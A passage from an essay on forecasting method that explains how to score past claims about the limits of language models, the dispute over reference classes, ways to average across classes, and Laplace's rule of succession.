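Anyone who makes a count should write down a rule for which claims to include before looking at what happened to them. For Collins's claim, the rule might admit signed articles and conference papers, published between January 2021 and September 2024, that say LLMs cannot do some named kind of intellectual work. The count might include one claim from each author and follow each claim for two years. Ideally, one person would pick the claims and another would look up what happened to them.

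The rule also has to cover claims that were out of date when they appeared. The LessWrong post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* discusses an article in which Marcus asked GPT-4o for a table of the American states and found several missing. The poster put the same questions to o1, an OpenAI model already on sale, and it made none of the mistakes Marcus had found. This doesn't refute a claim about GPT-4o, but if Marcus meant AI in general, his claim was false on the day of publication. A scorer can leave out such claims or record them as having lasted no time. Choosing between these options after seeing which one raises the rate would defeat the purpose of the count.

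### Judging by the original wording

Two people can use the same list and get very different rates if they disagree about what counts as a hit. Luu says in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil claim a set of his predictions was 86% accurate, and that their actual accuracy was 7%.

A scorer should go by the original wording of a claim, even when the result seems pedantic. In 2016 researchers asked AI experts when machines would reach various milestones. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress* reports that Zach Stein-Perlman, of the research group AI Impacts, counted two milestones as unmet, sorting very large lists efficiently and writing good Python code. He did so because the questions required a certain type of neural network to do these things in a certain way. Someone who asked only whether AI could now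 write good Python might well have counted that milestone as met.

A claim's wording matters most when a particular failure illustrates a general one. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, a 2022 post, Scott Alexander predicted that a slightly better language model would fix most of the silly mistakes that the image generator DALL-E was making. Marcus replied by proposing a bet that he and a colleague would need only a day with GPT-4 to find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that he turned it down because he expected them to succeed, so the two predictions were compatible. Claims that a model's successor will fail the same prompt often turn out to be false. But the claim that models of this kind will go on making mistakes about the physical world can remain true even if later models get every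 original example right. Scene Wiki's *GPT-3*, an index to Alexander's blog, quotes him as saying that a later version of GPT-3 got four of six prompts clearly right after the original had failed all six. That result refutes four claims about particular prompts and leaves two open, but it doesn't refute any claim about physical reasoning in general.

Counting outcomes also requires a rule for partial successes. The State of AI Report's *Predictions*, a scorecard for an annual review of the field, lists 78 forecasts. Its graders have scored 69 of them, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing and 57% if each counts for half. The scorecard covers many kinds of forecasts rather than limit claims, but it shows every forecast, including the misses, which almost nobody does for limit claims.

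The same scorecard shows why it helps to record when an outcome happened. The State of AI Report predicted in 2023 that some group would spend more than a billion dollars training a single model. Graders marked this as a miss a year later, but it has since come true. If a scorer of limit claims records the date each claim fell, rather than only whether it fell before a fixed deadline, others can later use the list for any time horizon.

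### Claims that still stand

A scorer should enter a claim that nobody has refuted as open, not as confirmed. It may be open because no system can do the task or because nobody has seriously tried, and how long it has stood matters a great deal.

In an invented example of 60 claims, 40 appeared at least two years ago and 20 appeared one year ago. Of the 40 older claims, 10 were refuted in their first year and 8 in their second. Of the 20 newer ones, 4 have been refuted so far. That makes 22 of 60, or 37%, which is too low an estimate of the share refuted within two years because the newer claims have had only one year.

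One remedy is to count only the older claims, of which 18 out of 40, or 45%, fell within two years. Another is to use all the claims and calculate survival one year at a time. In the first year, 14 of 60 claims fell, so 77% survived. Of the 30 older claims that entered a second year, 8 fell, so 73% survived. Multiplying the two rates gives a 56% chance of surviving both years and a 44% chance of falling. This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients joined a trial late. It assumes that newer claims will fare in their second year as older claims did, which may be wrong if models are improving faster than before.

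### Claims that fell together

According to the LessWrong post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, GPT-4, released in March 2023, solved 15 problems from Marcus that GPT-3 had failed. Counting these as 15 independent refutations would greatly exaggerate the evidence, because they all came from one release. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 a year later, all 15 claims might have stood for another year.

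Suppose a class has 24 claims. Fifteen concern short reasoning puzzles, and one new model solved them all. The other nine concern unrelated tasks. Separate advances have overturned three of these, and six are still open. Counted individually, 18 of the 24 claims have been overturned, or 75%. If the 15 puzzle claims count as one case, the figure is 4 of 10, or 40%.

A scorer can abuse this correction by merging only the claims that fell, which always lowers the rate. If the six open claims all depend on one missing ability, such as learning a physical skill from a few tries, they are also close to one case, and the result becomes 4 out of 5, or 80%. The scorer should therefore group claims by task and type of system before looking up the outcomes.

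"Close to one case" can be made more exact. If m claims have outcomes with a correlation of ρ between any two of them, they carry about as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent claims. For 15 claims with a correlation of 0.8, this comes to about 1.2. With a correlation of 0.2 it is about 4, and with none it is the full 15. Nobody knows the true correlation for limit claims, but it must be high for puzzles of one kind that the same model failed.

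Commenters on *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* also asked whether Marcus's questions were in the model's training data. If they were, the model's success refutes the claim that it can't answer those questions, but is much weaker evidence that it has the ability they were meant to test. A scorer who recorded the broader claim about that ability should try new questions of the same kind before counting it as refuted.

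### Why a remembered list misleads

Most people who have a view about limit claims rely on memory. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* warns planners against this, because the similar projects that come to mind most easily are usually the successful ones. The limit claims that are easiest to remember are probably the ones that turned out to be wrong. A sceptic's confident claim beside a screenshot of a model doing the task makes an entertaining post, but there is no event to write about when a claim holds up for two years.

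Selective memory can greatly inflate an estimate of how often claims that deep learning cannot do something are refuted. Suppose 30 of 100 such claims have been refuted, and an observer remembers 80% of those and 20% of the rest. The observer will recall 24 refuted claims and 14 that still stand, and will estimate that 63% are refuted, about twice the true rate.

Portside's *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong*, a reprint of a Vox newsletter article, gives a typical recollection. The reporter, who has covered AI for six years, describes hearing sceptics name tasks that LLMs would never do and then seeing someone get an LLM to do them, "like clockwork". The reporter may well be right that this happens often, but the article doesn't give the total number of such claims the reporter heard, so readers can't calculate how often they fail. The reporter also bookmarks confident claims that LLMs cannot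 do some complex reasoning task. This is a better habit because it records each claim before anyone knows whether it will prove false, provided that the reporter eventually checks every bookmark.

Lists that people compile to make a point have the same fault. GPT-4 solved all 15 problems on a list of GPT-3's failures, but the list comes from a post about how well GPT-4 did on them. The result is good evidence that a newer model can soon solve such problems, but poor evidence of how often claims about deep learning's limits turn out to be wrong.

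### A random sample of conjectures

Researchers in mathematics have recently used a random sample in place of a list of famous cases. Headlines about AI in mathematics report successes such as the Navier–Stokes result. One such success is enough to refute the claim that no model can settle an important open question, but it doesn't show how many questions the models tried and failed to settle.

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (October 2026), Jenne, Brown and colleagues set out to supply the missing denominator. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints and removed those that a language model judged already settled, leaving 1,924. They then drew 200 papers at random and took one conjecture at random from each, so that papers full of related conjectures would not dominate the sample. This is the same precaution as grouping limit claims that depend on one another.

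The models attempted the 200 conjectures in three rounds, with only unresolved conjectures going on to the next round. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a proof or counterexample for 82. Working from the earlier attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro proposed 26 more, and GPT-6 Astra Pro another 17. The total was 125, with 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A scorer who had stopped after the first round would have listed 118 conjectures as too hard for the models, yet 43 of those had a proposed solution by the end of the third. The same could happen to some of the remaining 75 with further attempts.

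Jenne and colleagues warn that their figures are not rates of newly solved problems. No expert checked the solutions. A fresh copy of the model that produced each solution reviewed it, and 84% passed, but the copy may miss the same errors as the original. Some counterexamples, such as a graph with a single vertex, worked only because the conjecture left out a condition that the mathematicians almost certainly intended. Nine of the proofs concerned conjectures that a later preprint had already settled.

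The one-vertex graph is a hard case for the rule about original wording, because it refutes the conjecture as printed. Mathematicians often leave assumptions unstated or put them elsewhere in the paper, and writers of limit claims do the same. A scorer can read the whole original text for conditions the author had already made clear, and ignore any the author adds after the claim has failed. If doubt remains, the scorer can record one verdict on the literal wording and another on its evident meaning, and report both rates.

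Jenne and colleagues sampled at random from a known population, so the sampling error on their 125 out of 200 is only about seven percentage points either way. The uncertainty about how many of the 125 are correct is much larger, and a bigger sample wouldn't reduce it. The result also applies only to conjectures like those in the sample. Mathematicians sometimes publish conjectures that nobody has yet tried hard to prove, so the rate could be far lower for famous problems that experts have failed to solve for decades.

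Someone could fill the gap in the record of limit claims in the same way. They would draw papers at random from the 14,648 in *LLLMs*, take one limit claim from each paper that makes one, and use only the paper's text to write down what result would refute it. Only after that would they look for a system that had done the task. The resulting refutation rate would cover research papers and not essays like Collins's, but it would be the first for limit claims with a known denominator. Even a hundred usable claims would be enough to estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points, if their outcomes were independent.

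## When people choose different reference classes

Two people can count past claims carefully and still disagree because they counted different sets. One reader might compare Collins's claim about frontier science with earlier claims that LLMs could not do some kind of intellectual work, and find that most were soon refuted. Another might compare it with earlier announcements that AI was about to take over some profession, and find that most did not come true. If each then responds to the other's reference class by proposing one that supports their own conclusion, the exchange is called reference class tennis.

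A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to taw (2009), *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, gave the example of meeting a bear. The commenter said that most land mammals are not dangerous but most carnivorous predators are, and a bear belongs to both classes. In response, taw said that the vast majority of carnivorous predators are probably tiny insects, so that class is even safer than land mammals, and thought "animals bigger than me" would be a better choice. Other readers then argued about whether large or small animals hurt more people.

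### How the argument began

People had this dispute before it had a name. In October 2005 the economist Robin Hanson wrote to a mailing list about a paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo on the outside view. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, he asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that will produce an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations took.

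Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at an institute concerned with advanced AI, replied that no past situation was similar enough to give an outside view of when AI would arrive. Hanson then proposed a class containing every event that somebody had predicted while calling it unprecedented. One could check how many of these events happened and how long they took, and use regression to allow for other features of the predictions.

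Yudkowsky (2005) objected that anyone who makes up a reference class after posing the question already has a good idea of what it will show. He asked why the class shouldn't be predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody had a ready-made list of cases, he argued, so whoever compiled one would tend to remember the cases that suited their thesis. He accepted Kahneman's textbook story because the class there was obvious. For him, taking an outside view means asking an expert or checking a statistical paper to find out what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing.

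The same day, Hanson replied that Kahneman and Lovallo had set no such strict condition. They had warned of the opposite mistake, that people treat a problem as unique even when they could compare it with others. He agreed that leaving out cases because you know which way they would push the result introduces bias. But he thought the inside view was so often bad that a crude outside view was usually a big improvement.

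Both points apply to limit claims. A written inclusion rule partly answers Yudkowsky's objection, because it stops people from admitting or rejecting cases one at a time. But anyone who has followed AI for a few years knows roughly which kinds of claim failed and can write the rule to get the result they want. Hanson's point is a reason to count past claims anyway, since a reader who refuses to compare a new claim with any others must rely on the same intuitions that led to the disagreement.

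Yudkowsky also wrote of "a game of reference class tennis" in a 2009 comment. No earlier use of the phrase has been found, though he may have used it before. He was replying to a post by taw about scientific findings that contrarians dispute, such as those on global warming. Climate scientists belong to mainstream science, which is usually right, but taw suggested that they also belong to politicised science, which has a worse record. Yudkowsky thought people often disagree about reference classes because their beliefs come partly from intuitions they can't inspect, and they try to share an intuition by pointing to cases that look similar. His rule was to stop comparing and study the causes at work in the thing itself.

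Another commenter replied that this often takes too much effort. A sixteen-year-old can't check how many protons a gold atom has, and has to judge whom to believe. Most people who read a claim that transformers can't reason are in a similar position.

### Three classes for one event

Yudkowsky's 2010 post *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* contains the best-known example. The event is the arrival of AI that can improve itself.

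| Forecaster | Reference class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs that a new world, good or evil, is about to come | It won't happen, because such beliefs have allegedly never come true |
| Hanson | Shifts to a faster kind of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry | The economy will come to double every one to two weeks |
| Yudkowsky, if he had to play | The origin of life, and the point at which humans began to design things as well as evolution | Anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too cautious |

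Whatever happens, one of the three can say afterwards that their class was the right one. If nothing happens, the prediction will have resembled failed prophecies, and if the whole economy speeds up, it will have resembled the invention of farming. Yudkowsky concludes that none of the classes helps much in advance.

Hanson objected in the comments to the suggestion that he wanted to cut off argument, since he had spent more time than most on Yudkowsky's ideas. He also described the inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum. Forecasters near the outside end use simple features whose value is widely known, while those near the inside end use longer chains of inference and concepts about internal workings. He thought the important question was how well grounded the concepts are.

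Yudkowsky replied that it wasn't clear how anyone could proceed once Hanson had declared his own concepts closer to the surface. Hanson answered that they should talk frankly about the possible concepts and how reliable each had been, and asked him to look at how others had fared with "intelligence" and "self-improving". They also disagreed about whether aliens who heard broadcasts from Earth would be peaceful. Hanson thought the obvious reference class was earlier contacts between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't instead extrapolate the trend of those contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advanced, and predict extremely peaceful aliens. He didn't believe this prediction himself, but was objecting that people make a "selective search for a reference class that supports a foregone conclusion" and then present the result as the outside view.

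### How alike the cases must be

Yudkowsky's post also proposes that a reference class is good enough if the new case differs from the past cases no more than they differ from each other, and if similar forces are at work in all of them.

Yudkowsky's examples come from experiments on planning. Researchers asked one group exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping, and they expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, asked only when they would finish, said four days before. Both groups actually finished about three days before. In another study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. A student's next essay is about as similar to the last three as those three are to one another. Yudkowsky compares predicting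 it to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls.

Hanson's growth figures are a harder case. As Yudkowsky reports them, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years, the number of farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy, most recently, every 15 years. Each shift therefore made growth about 60 to 270 times faster. But there are only three shifts, and the figures measure brain size, then population, then economic output. A fourth shift might differ from these three no more than they differ from each other, so the class could pass the first half of Yudkowsky's test. It would still be a poor guide, because we can learn little about the forces behind the shifts from three such different cases.

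To apply the test to limit claims, a reader can list a few features of each claim that might affect how long it lasts, such as whether a computer can grade the answers, whether the author tested a model, and whether the claim is about one skill or many. Suppose there are six yes-or-no features, and two past claims picked at random differ on 1.5 of them on average. A new claim that differs from the past ones on an average of 1.6 features fits the class, but if it differs on an average of four, it doesn't fit, and the past claims can serve as an analogy but can't supply a base rate.

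By this standard, a claim that no model can solve some new problem in group theory fits well among earlier claims about single mathematics problems. Collins's claim doesn't fit there, because it concerns a community's language and there is no answer key. It would fit more easily among all published claims about what AI cannot do, but that fit means little because those claims already differ on so many features.

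### The proposal to stop saying "outside view"

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought the term "outside view" was itself causing trouble. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute, he lists things he has heard people call an outside view. They include reference class forecasting, extending a trend, deferring to experts, adjusting for a suspected bias, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. A well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive is on both this list and his list of things people call inside views.

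Kokotajlo guesses that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class. Experiments support reference class forecasting, and his main worry is that people extend its good reputation to methods that nobody has tested in the same way. He doesn't object to any of these methods, but he wants people to name the one they are using. "I'm deferring to the markets" and "this sounds too weird to me" are open to different objections, and a listener can't choose the right objection without knowing which method the speaker is using.

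One reviewer objected to the proposal because the distinction between the two views was too useful to lose the words for it, and noted that "tabooing" a word originally meant avoiding it briefly to recover the idea behind it, then using it again. Others preferred the smaller change from "the outside view" to "an outside view", which makes clear that there are several. Yudkowsky shared many of Kokotajlo's concerns but predicted that people would keep choosing the cases that suited them and simply call this reference class forecasting.

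Another critic's argument about forecasting tournaments also applies to reference class tennis. In the tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, every question belonged to many classes and forecasters chose among them by judgement. The best forecasters still did well, so having to choose a class doesn't by itself make reference classes useless. The critic allowed that the problem might be much larger for other questions. Most tournament questions were about politics and economics and had an answer within a year or so. Forecasters who chose poor classes therefore found out soon, but someone who chooses a poor class for "deep learning will never do this" may not find out for decades.

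*Multitudinous outside views* (2020), written by a superforecaster, considers how likely Kim Jong Un is to survive the next few years. He was a 37-year-old man in a country where male life expectancy is 68. His brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. One could also look at dictators of small countries, or at dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Gaddafi was killed after giving up his weapons programme, a class that contains only him. A demographer and a political scientist would choose different classes because they have different models of what kills people like Kim. Choosing a reference class therefore already involves an inside view, including when the claim is about AI.

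### "Like clockwork"

In the most common version of this dispute about AI, one side points to the record of failed scepticism and the other to the record of failed hype. The reporter whose article Portside reprinted, and who saw sceptics' limits fall "like clockwork", was writing about straightforward tasks that supposedly needed "true intelligence", such as programming. Experts used to tell the reporter that deep learning could never be used for it. A reader who puts a new claim about a limit in this class will expect it to fail within a few years or even months.

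The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* (2022). They accept that deep learning researchers have a history of proving sceptics wrong, having persevered with neural networks when the data and computing power of the 1980s weren't enough to show what the networks could do. But Narayanan and Kapoor think these researchers are now too quick to dismiss anyone who says AI can't predict crime or job performance. The old obstacles were technical, and in their view the new ones are partly social, so overcoming the first kind is weak evidence that researchers can overcome the second.

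They divide problems into perception (such as recognising objects in images), judgement, and predicting what will happen to people. For the last, they say, the best systems had low accuracy and struggled to beat simple regression. They also mention a team of data scientists working on car finance who had great difficulty even defining what their system should predict, whereas chess and Go have a clear winner. Where a single failure can be catastrophic, as in medicine or driving, a usable product may still be years away after a good result in the laboratory.

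According to the post's subtitle, the past doesn't predict the future. Taken literally, this would rule out every outside view, including those Narayanan and Kapoor use themselves. They point out that predictions about self-driving cars and obsolete professions hadn't come true, and that engineering products often take five or ten years to go from a successful prototype to the mass market. Their stronger argument is that the class of refuted limit claims consists mostly of claims about technical tasks with clear answers, and that a claim about a messy social problem doesn't belong in it.

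This boundary is less clear than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor call some tasks in computer vision and natural language processing highly circumscribed, such as recognising objects, and they doubt that good benchmark scores in either field carry over to real use. A commenter under the post, herself a critic of hype, thought they were calling all of language processing circumscribed and objected that only some of its tasks are. If much of language is messy, the progress of LLMs since 2022 is some evidence about what deep learning can do in other messy fields.

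Both sides could be right about their own examples. Evidence that AI still predicts crime badly doesn't refute the reporter, because predicting crime was never a "straightforward task", and a model that writes good programs doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. The two sides disagree only about new claims that could belong to either class, such as Collins's. It says that a task needs something like true intelligence, as the claims in the reporter's class do. But the difficulty Collins describes, deciding what counts as data in the first place, is very close to the car finance team's trouble.

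A count could settle this if both sides agreed to it beforehand. People who don't know the outcomes would sort a random sample of old claims about deep learning's limits by whether the task has clear answers. If the two groups were refuted equally often, Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction would make no difference to the forecast, and the reporter's experience would carry over to claims like Collins's. If claims about tasks without clear answers were refuted much less often, Collins's claim would be safer.

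The sample wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose 14 of 20 claims about clear tasks had been refuted, but only 5 of 20 claims about other tasks. If the kind of task made no difference, the chance of a gap at least that large in the same direction would be about 1 in 200. If the counts were instead 4 of 5 and 1 of 5, the chance would be about 1 in 10, and neither side would have much reason to change its mind.

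The scorer would have to judge the two groups by the same standard. A claim about a task without clear answers is harder to refute on paper, even when a system has done the task, because people can still argue about whether it did. Some of the gap might therefore come from the judging. Claims about use would also need their own entries. "AI cannot read X-rays as well as a radiologist" and "AI will not replace radiologists" would be refuted by different results, and only the first is strictly about ability.

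### Ways to end the exchange

Yudkowsky's own suggestion, in his reply to Hanson, was to list the events that each side is using as evidence, without the labels, and see how much they still seem to say about the new case. "Sceptics have been wrong again and again" and "AI always disappoints" are labels. Here are some of the events behind them, taken from cases described above:

- In 2020 two linguists tried an addition problem on GPT-2, which got it wrong, and argued that it was beyond any model trained only on text. GPT-3 could do small sums the same year.
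- In the summer of 2025, 16 models failed a group theory problem in one attempt each. Within months there were reports that a newer model had solved it.
- In 2026 there was still no car that could drive itself anywhere a person could.

We want to forecast whether, by the end of 2029, specialists will adopt a concept that a language model proposed for something they had no word for. The sum and the group theory problem on the list seem to be weak evidence about whether this will happen. They do show that a limit observed in one model can disappear with the next. The missing car shows that a task can remain unsolved for years after developers begin serious work on it.

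Some disputes will end at this point, because one side sees that its cases are too different. Otherwise, the two sides can agree on a class before either knows its rate. Each writes down which features of a claim matter and why, they settle on a rule, and somebody else does the counting. A commenter under taw's post recommended using the overlap of the two proposed classes. If one side wants claims about intellectual work and the other wants claims about tasks without clear answers, they can count claims that are about both. The overlap is closer to the new case than either class, but it is also smaller, and narrowing it several more times can leave too few cases to give a useful rate.

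Hanson's regression avoids choosing one class. A scorer would record many features of many claims and estimate from the outcomes how much each feature matters. This takes a lot of data. A common rule of thumb is at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for every feature, so six features would take about 60 refuted claims and 60 that had survived. In a comment on taw's post, Hanson also proposed collecting past disputes, recording what each style of reasoning had suggested, and checking which style had been right. Doing this for AI disputes would show whether people who trusted reference classes had done better than people who trusted their account of the causes.

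A good model of the situation can also help you decide what to count. The superforecaster had to predict the price of Tesla shares when it was $1,800, but for 90% of the previous year it had been between $200 and $1,000, so past prices were a useless reference class. If share prices move roughly at random, it is better to compare how much they move in six months, which the market already estimates through the prices of options. For claims about the limits of deep learning, the equivalent might be to count new generations of models instead of years, on the theory that most claims are refuted when a better model comes out. Two people with different reference classes may find that their rates agree once they both count this way.

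### Averaging across classes

Sometimes two or three classes remain and nobody can show that one is best. A forecaster can then use them all, as the superforecaster recommends. Suppose that 95% of the claims in one class were refuted within two years, 60% in another and 30% in a third. If the three deserve equal weight, the plain average is

(95 + 60 + 30) / 3 = 61.7%.

Another method is to average the logarithms of the odds, which for three classes amounts to taking the cube root of the product of the odds. The odds of refutation are 19 to 1 in the first class, 1.5 to 1 in the second and about 0.43 to 1 in the third. Their product is 12.2, and its cube root is 2.3. Odds of 2.3 to 1 are a probability of 2.3/3.3, or about 70%.

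The results differ because the two methods measure distance differently. On the ordinary scale, 95% is 35 points above 60%, and 30% is 30 points below it, so the outer classes nearly balance. On the log-odds scale, 95% is about twice as far from 60% as 30% is, because going from 60% to 95% multiplies the odds by almost 13, while going from 60% to 30% divides them by 3.5. The class with the extreme rate therefore has more influence on the result on this scale.

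The plain average is right if exactly one of the classes is the proper comparison and the forecaster doesn't know which. Each class's weight is then the probability that it is the proper one, and the average follows from the rules of probability. If there's a one-in-three chance that the true rate is 95%, and the same for 60% and 30%, the chance of refutation is 61.7%.

Averaging log-odds makes more sense if each class is a partial view of the same claim, as if three specialists had looked at different features of it. A specialist who says 95% is claiming to know something definite. With this method, a forecaster can also conveniently update on new evidence before or after averaging. Suppose a serious attempt at the task fails, and this failure is twice as likely if the claim will stand as if somebody will refute it. The odds of refutation then halve. The forecaster gets 54% whether they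 halve the odds for each class and then average the log-odds, or average first and then halve.

With a plain average, the order of averaging and halving the odds matters. Halving the odds in each class first gives rates of 90%, 43% and 18%, which average 50%. Averaging first and then halving the odds gives 45%. The second answer is right when exactly one class is the proper comparison. A failed attempt is less surprising if the true rate is 30% than if it is 95%, so it should also move weight from the 95% class towards the 30% class, but the first calculation leaves the weights unchanged.

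Averaging log-odds has a serious weakness when classes are small. If the 95% comes from 19 refuted claims out of 20, and a scorer decides that one of the 19 still stands, the rate falls to 90%. The plain average drops by less than two points, to 60%, but the average in log-odds drops from 70% to 64%. If all 20 claims had been refuted, the odds would be infinite and the combined forecast would be 100%, whatever the other two classes showed. taw's class, with its alleged success rate of zero, would override every other class in the same way. The plain average is the better default for limit claims, because their classes are small and the question is usually which class is the right comparison.

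Equal weights are also a choice. A reader who thinks Collins's claim most resembles the third class might give the three classes weights of 20%, 30% and 50%. The weighted average is then 52%, or 57% if taken in log-odds. One commenter on the superforecaster's post argued for weights that reflect how relevant each class is and how much the classes overlap. If two classes contain mostly the same claims, they should share one weight, since otherwise those claims count twice. The superforecaster replied that weights were better than nothing but no substitute for a good model, and another reader offered $100 to anyone who could solve the problem by the end of the following year.

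Because people can disagree about the weights, a forecast should include them along with the separate rates. If it reads "About 62%, from classes at 95%, 60% and 30% with equal weight", a critic can see exactly what to dispute. Someone who thinks the first class is irrelevant can remove it and get 45%. The spread also shows whether it is worth working out which class is the best comparison. Here, finding out that the third class is the right one would lower the forecast by more than 30 points. If the rates had been 60%, 62% and 63%, the choice would hardly matter, and the reader could go straight to the evidence about the particular claim.

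## Laplace's rule of succession and better starting probabilities

A forecaster who has settled on a reference class may find only ten claims in it. If nine of them fell within two years, the observed rate is 90%. If all ten fell, the rate is 100%, and a forecaster who adopted it as a credence would be certain, because of ten cases, that the eleventh claim will fall too. The usual remedy is the rule of succession, a formula by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After s successes in n trials, the chance of a success on the next trial is

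(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Here a trial is one past claim that somebody followed for two years, and a success is its refutation. If nine of ten claims were refuted, the rule gives a probability of 10/12, or about 83%, that the next one will be. Ten out of ten gives 11/12, or 92%, and none out of ten gives 1/12, or 8%.

### Where the formula comes from

The derivation assumes that every claim in the class has the same chance, p, of being refuted within two years, and that nobody knows p. The forecaster therefore needs a prior, a distribution of their belief over the possible values of p before they look at the record. Laplace used the uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

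For a given p, the chance of a particular record with s refuted claims and n − s surviving ones is pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. Because the prior is flat, Bayes' rule makes the forecaster's belief in each value of p proportional to this quantity. The chance that the next claim falls is the average of p under those beliefs, or

∫ pˢ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp / ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Integrals of this kind have a known value: for whole numbers a and b, ∫ pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ dp equals a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, where a! means 1 × 2 × … × a. The top is therefore (s + 1)! (n − s)! / (n + 2)! and the bottom is s! (n − s)! / (n + 1)!. Almost everything cancels in the division, which leaves (s + 1)/(n + 2).

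Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, an online explainer, also gives a proof without calculus, using the billiard table that Thomas Bayes imagined in the essay containing his theorem. Suppose you roll one ball and mark where it stops, then roll ten more, and nine stop to the left of the mark and one to the right. The eleven balls leave twelve gaps where the next ball could stop, counting the two ends. All orderings of the balls are equally likely, so the next ball has the same chance of landing in each gap. Ten of the twelve gaps are to the left of the mark, so the next ball has a 10/12 chance of stopping there.

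Under the rule, the first of two new claims has a 10/12 chance of being overturned. If it is, the estimate for the second rises to 11/13. The chance that both are overturned is therefore 10/12 × 11/13, or 71%. Squaring the first estimate, 83%, gives 69%, which is slightly too low.

Ten claims leave p very uncertain. *Laws of Succession*, a blog post on Entropic Thoughts, gives a quick way to estimate a 95% range, which is to add two successes and two failures to the record and then go two standard errors either side of the new proportion. For nine refutations in ten claims, the range is centred on 11/14, or 79%, and runs from 57% to 100%. Laplace's rule still gives 83% for the next claim, but with so wide a range, a forecaster should be ready to revise that figure substantially as more cases come in.

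### Other priors

Laplace's formula gives the same answer as if the forecaster had already seen one refuted claim and one surviving claim before opening the record. Other priors correspond to other imaginary claims. The convenient family is the beta priors, which have two adjustable numbers, a and b, and lead to

(s + a) / (n + a + b).

The uniform prior has a = b = 1. The Jeffreys prior has a = b = ½ and gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1, which suits a forecaster who suspects that claims of a given kind nearly all fall or nearly all stand. A forecaster who knows that 40% of claims in a broader class fell, and treats that knowledge as worth ten cases, would use a = 4 and b = 6.

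| Record | Uniform prior | Jeffreys' prior | Prior worth 4 refuted claims in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 refuted | 20.0% | 12.5% | 30.8% |
| 9 of 10 refuted | 83.3% | 86.4% | 65.0% |
| 90 of 100 refuted | 89.2% | 89.6% | 85.5% |
| 900 of 1,000 refuted | 89.9% | 90.0% | 89.5% |

With 100 cases, the choice between the uniform prior and Jeffreys' prior hardly matters. With ten, it shifts the forecast by three percentage points, and a prior based on knowledge of a broader class shifts it by 18. Classes of limit claims are usually small, and they shrink further when a scorer groups claims that were refuted together. If one new model refuted nine of the ten claims and those nine count as one case, the record is one refutation out of two, and Laplace's rule gives 50%.

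The number of categories a scorer uses also affects the answer. The English logician W. E. Johnson extended the formula to more than two outcomes, as Zabell (1989) recounts in *The Rule of Succession*. With t possible outcomes, one that has occurred m times in M trials has a (m + 1)/(M + t) chance of occurring next. Suppose that seven claims out of ten have fallen, two still stand and judges can't agree on the last. Johnson's formula gives the next claim an 8/13 chance of falling, or 62%. If the scorer had counted the disputed claim as still standing, the chance would have been 8/12, or 67%. The third category lowers the estimate because it adds an imaginary claim that didn't fall.

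### When there are only years to count

Sometimes a forecaster has no useful reference class, only a task that people have tried for some years without success. An obvious approach is to treat each year as a trial.

Laplace did much the same with sunrises. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise again at 1,826,214 to 1. Later writers ridiculed him for this, but Zabell points out that Laplace went on to write that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. His figure was for a person who knew only the count, and so is a starting probability for a limit claim.

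Laplace's rule is harder to apply to years than to past claims. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022), published by the research group Epoch AI, illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary region where seismologists have recorded no earthquake for ten years. The region's architects want to know the chance that the next decade will also have no earthquakes.

Ada, the chief seismologist, treats the decade as one trial without an earthquake. By Laplace's rule the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 1/3, so the chance of a quiet one is 2/3. Her assistant, Byron, treats it as ten trials. After ten quiet years the chance of another is 11/12, after eleven it is 12/13, and so on, which gives

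11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21,

or about 52%. If Byron had divided the decade into N equal periods, the answer would have been (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which approaches one half as N grows. Nothing about the ground depends on whether he counts in months or years.

Ada and Byron disagree because Ada applied a uniform prior to decades and Byron applied one to years. Before seeing any data, Ada gave a quiet decade a chance of 1/2. Byron's prior implied a chance of 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11, or 1/11, so he began with a 10/11 chance of at least one earthquake in the decade.

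One way out is to make the periods ever shorter. Divide the T years without success into N equal periods, so that the next t years contain N × t/T of them. Multiplying the chances as Byron did, and cancelling, gives the chance of no success in the next t years:

(N + 1) / (N + N × t/T + 1).

As N grows, the two 1s cease to matter, and the expression approaches

1 / (1 + t/T).

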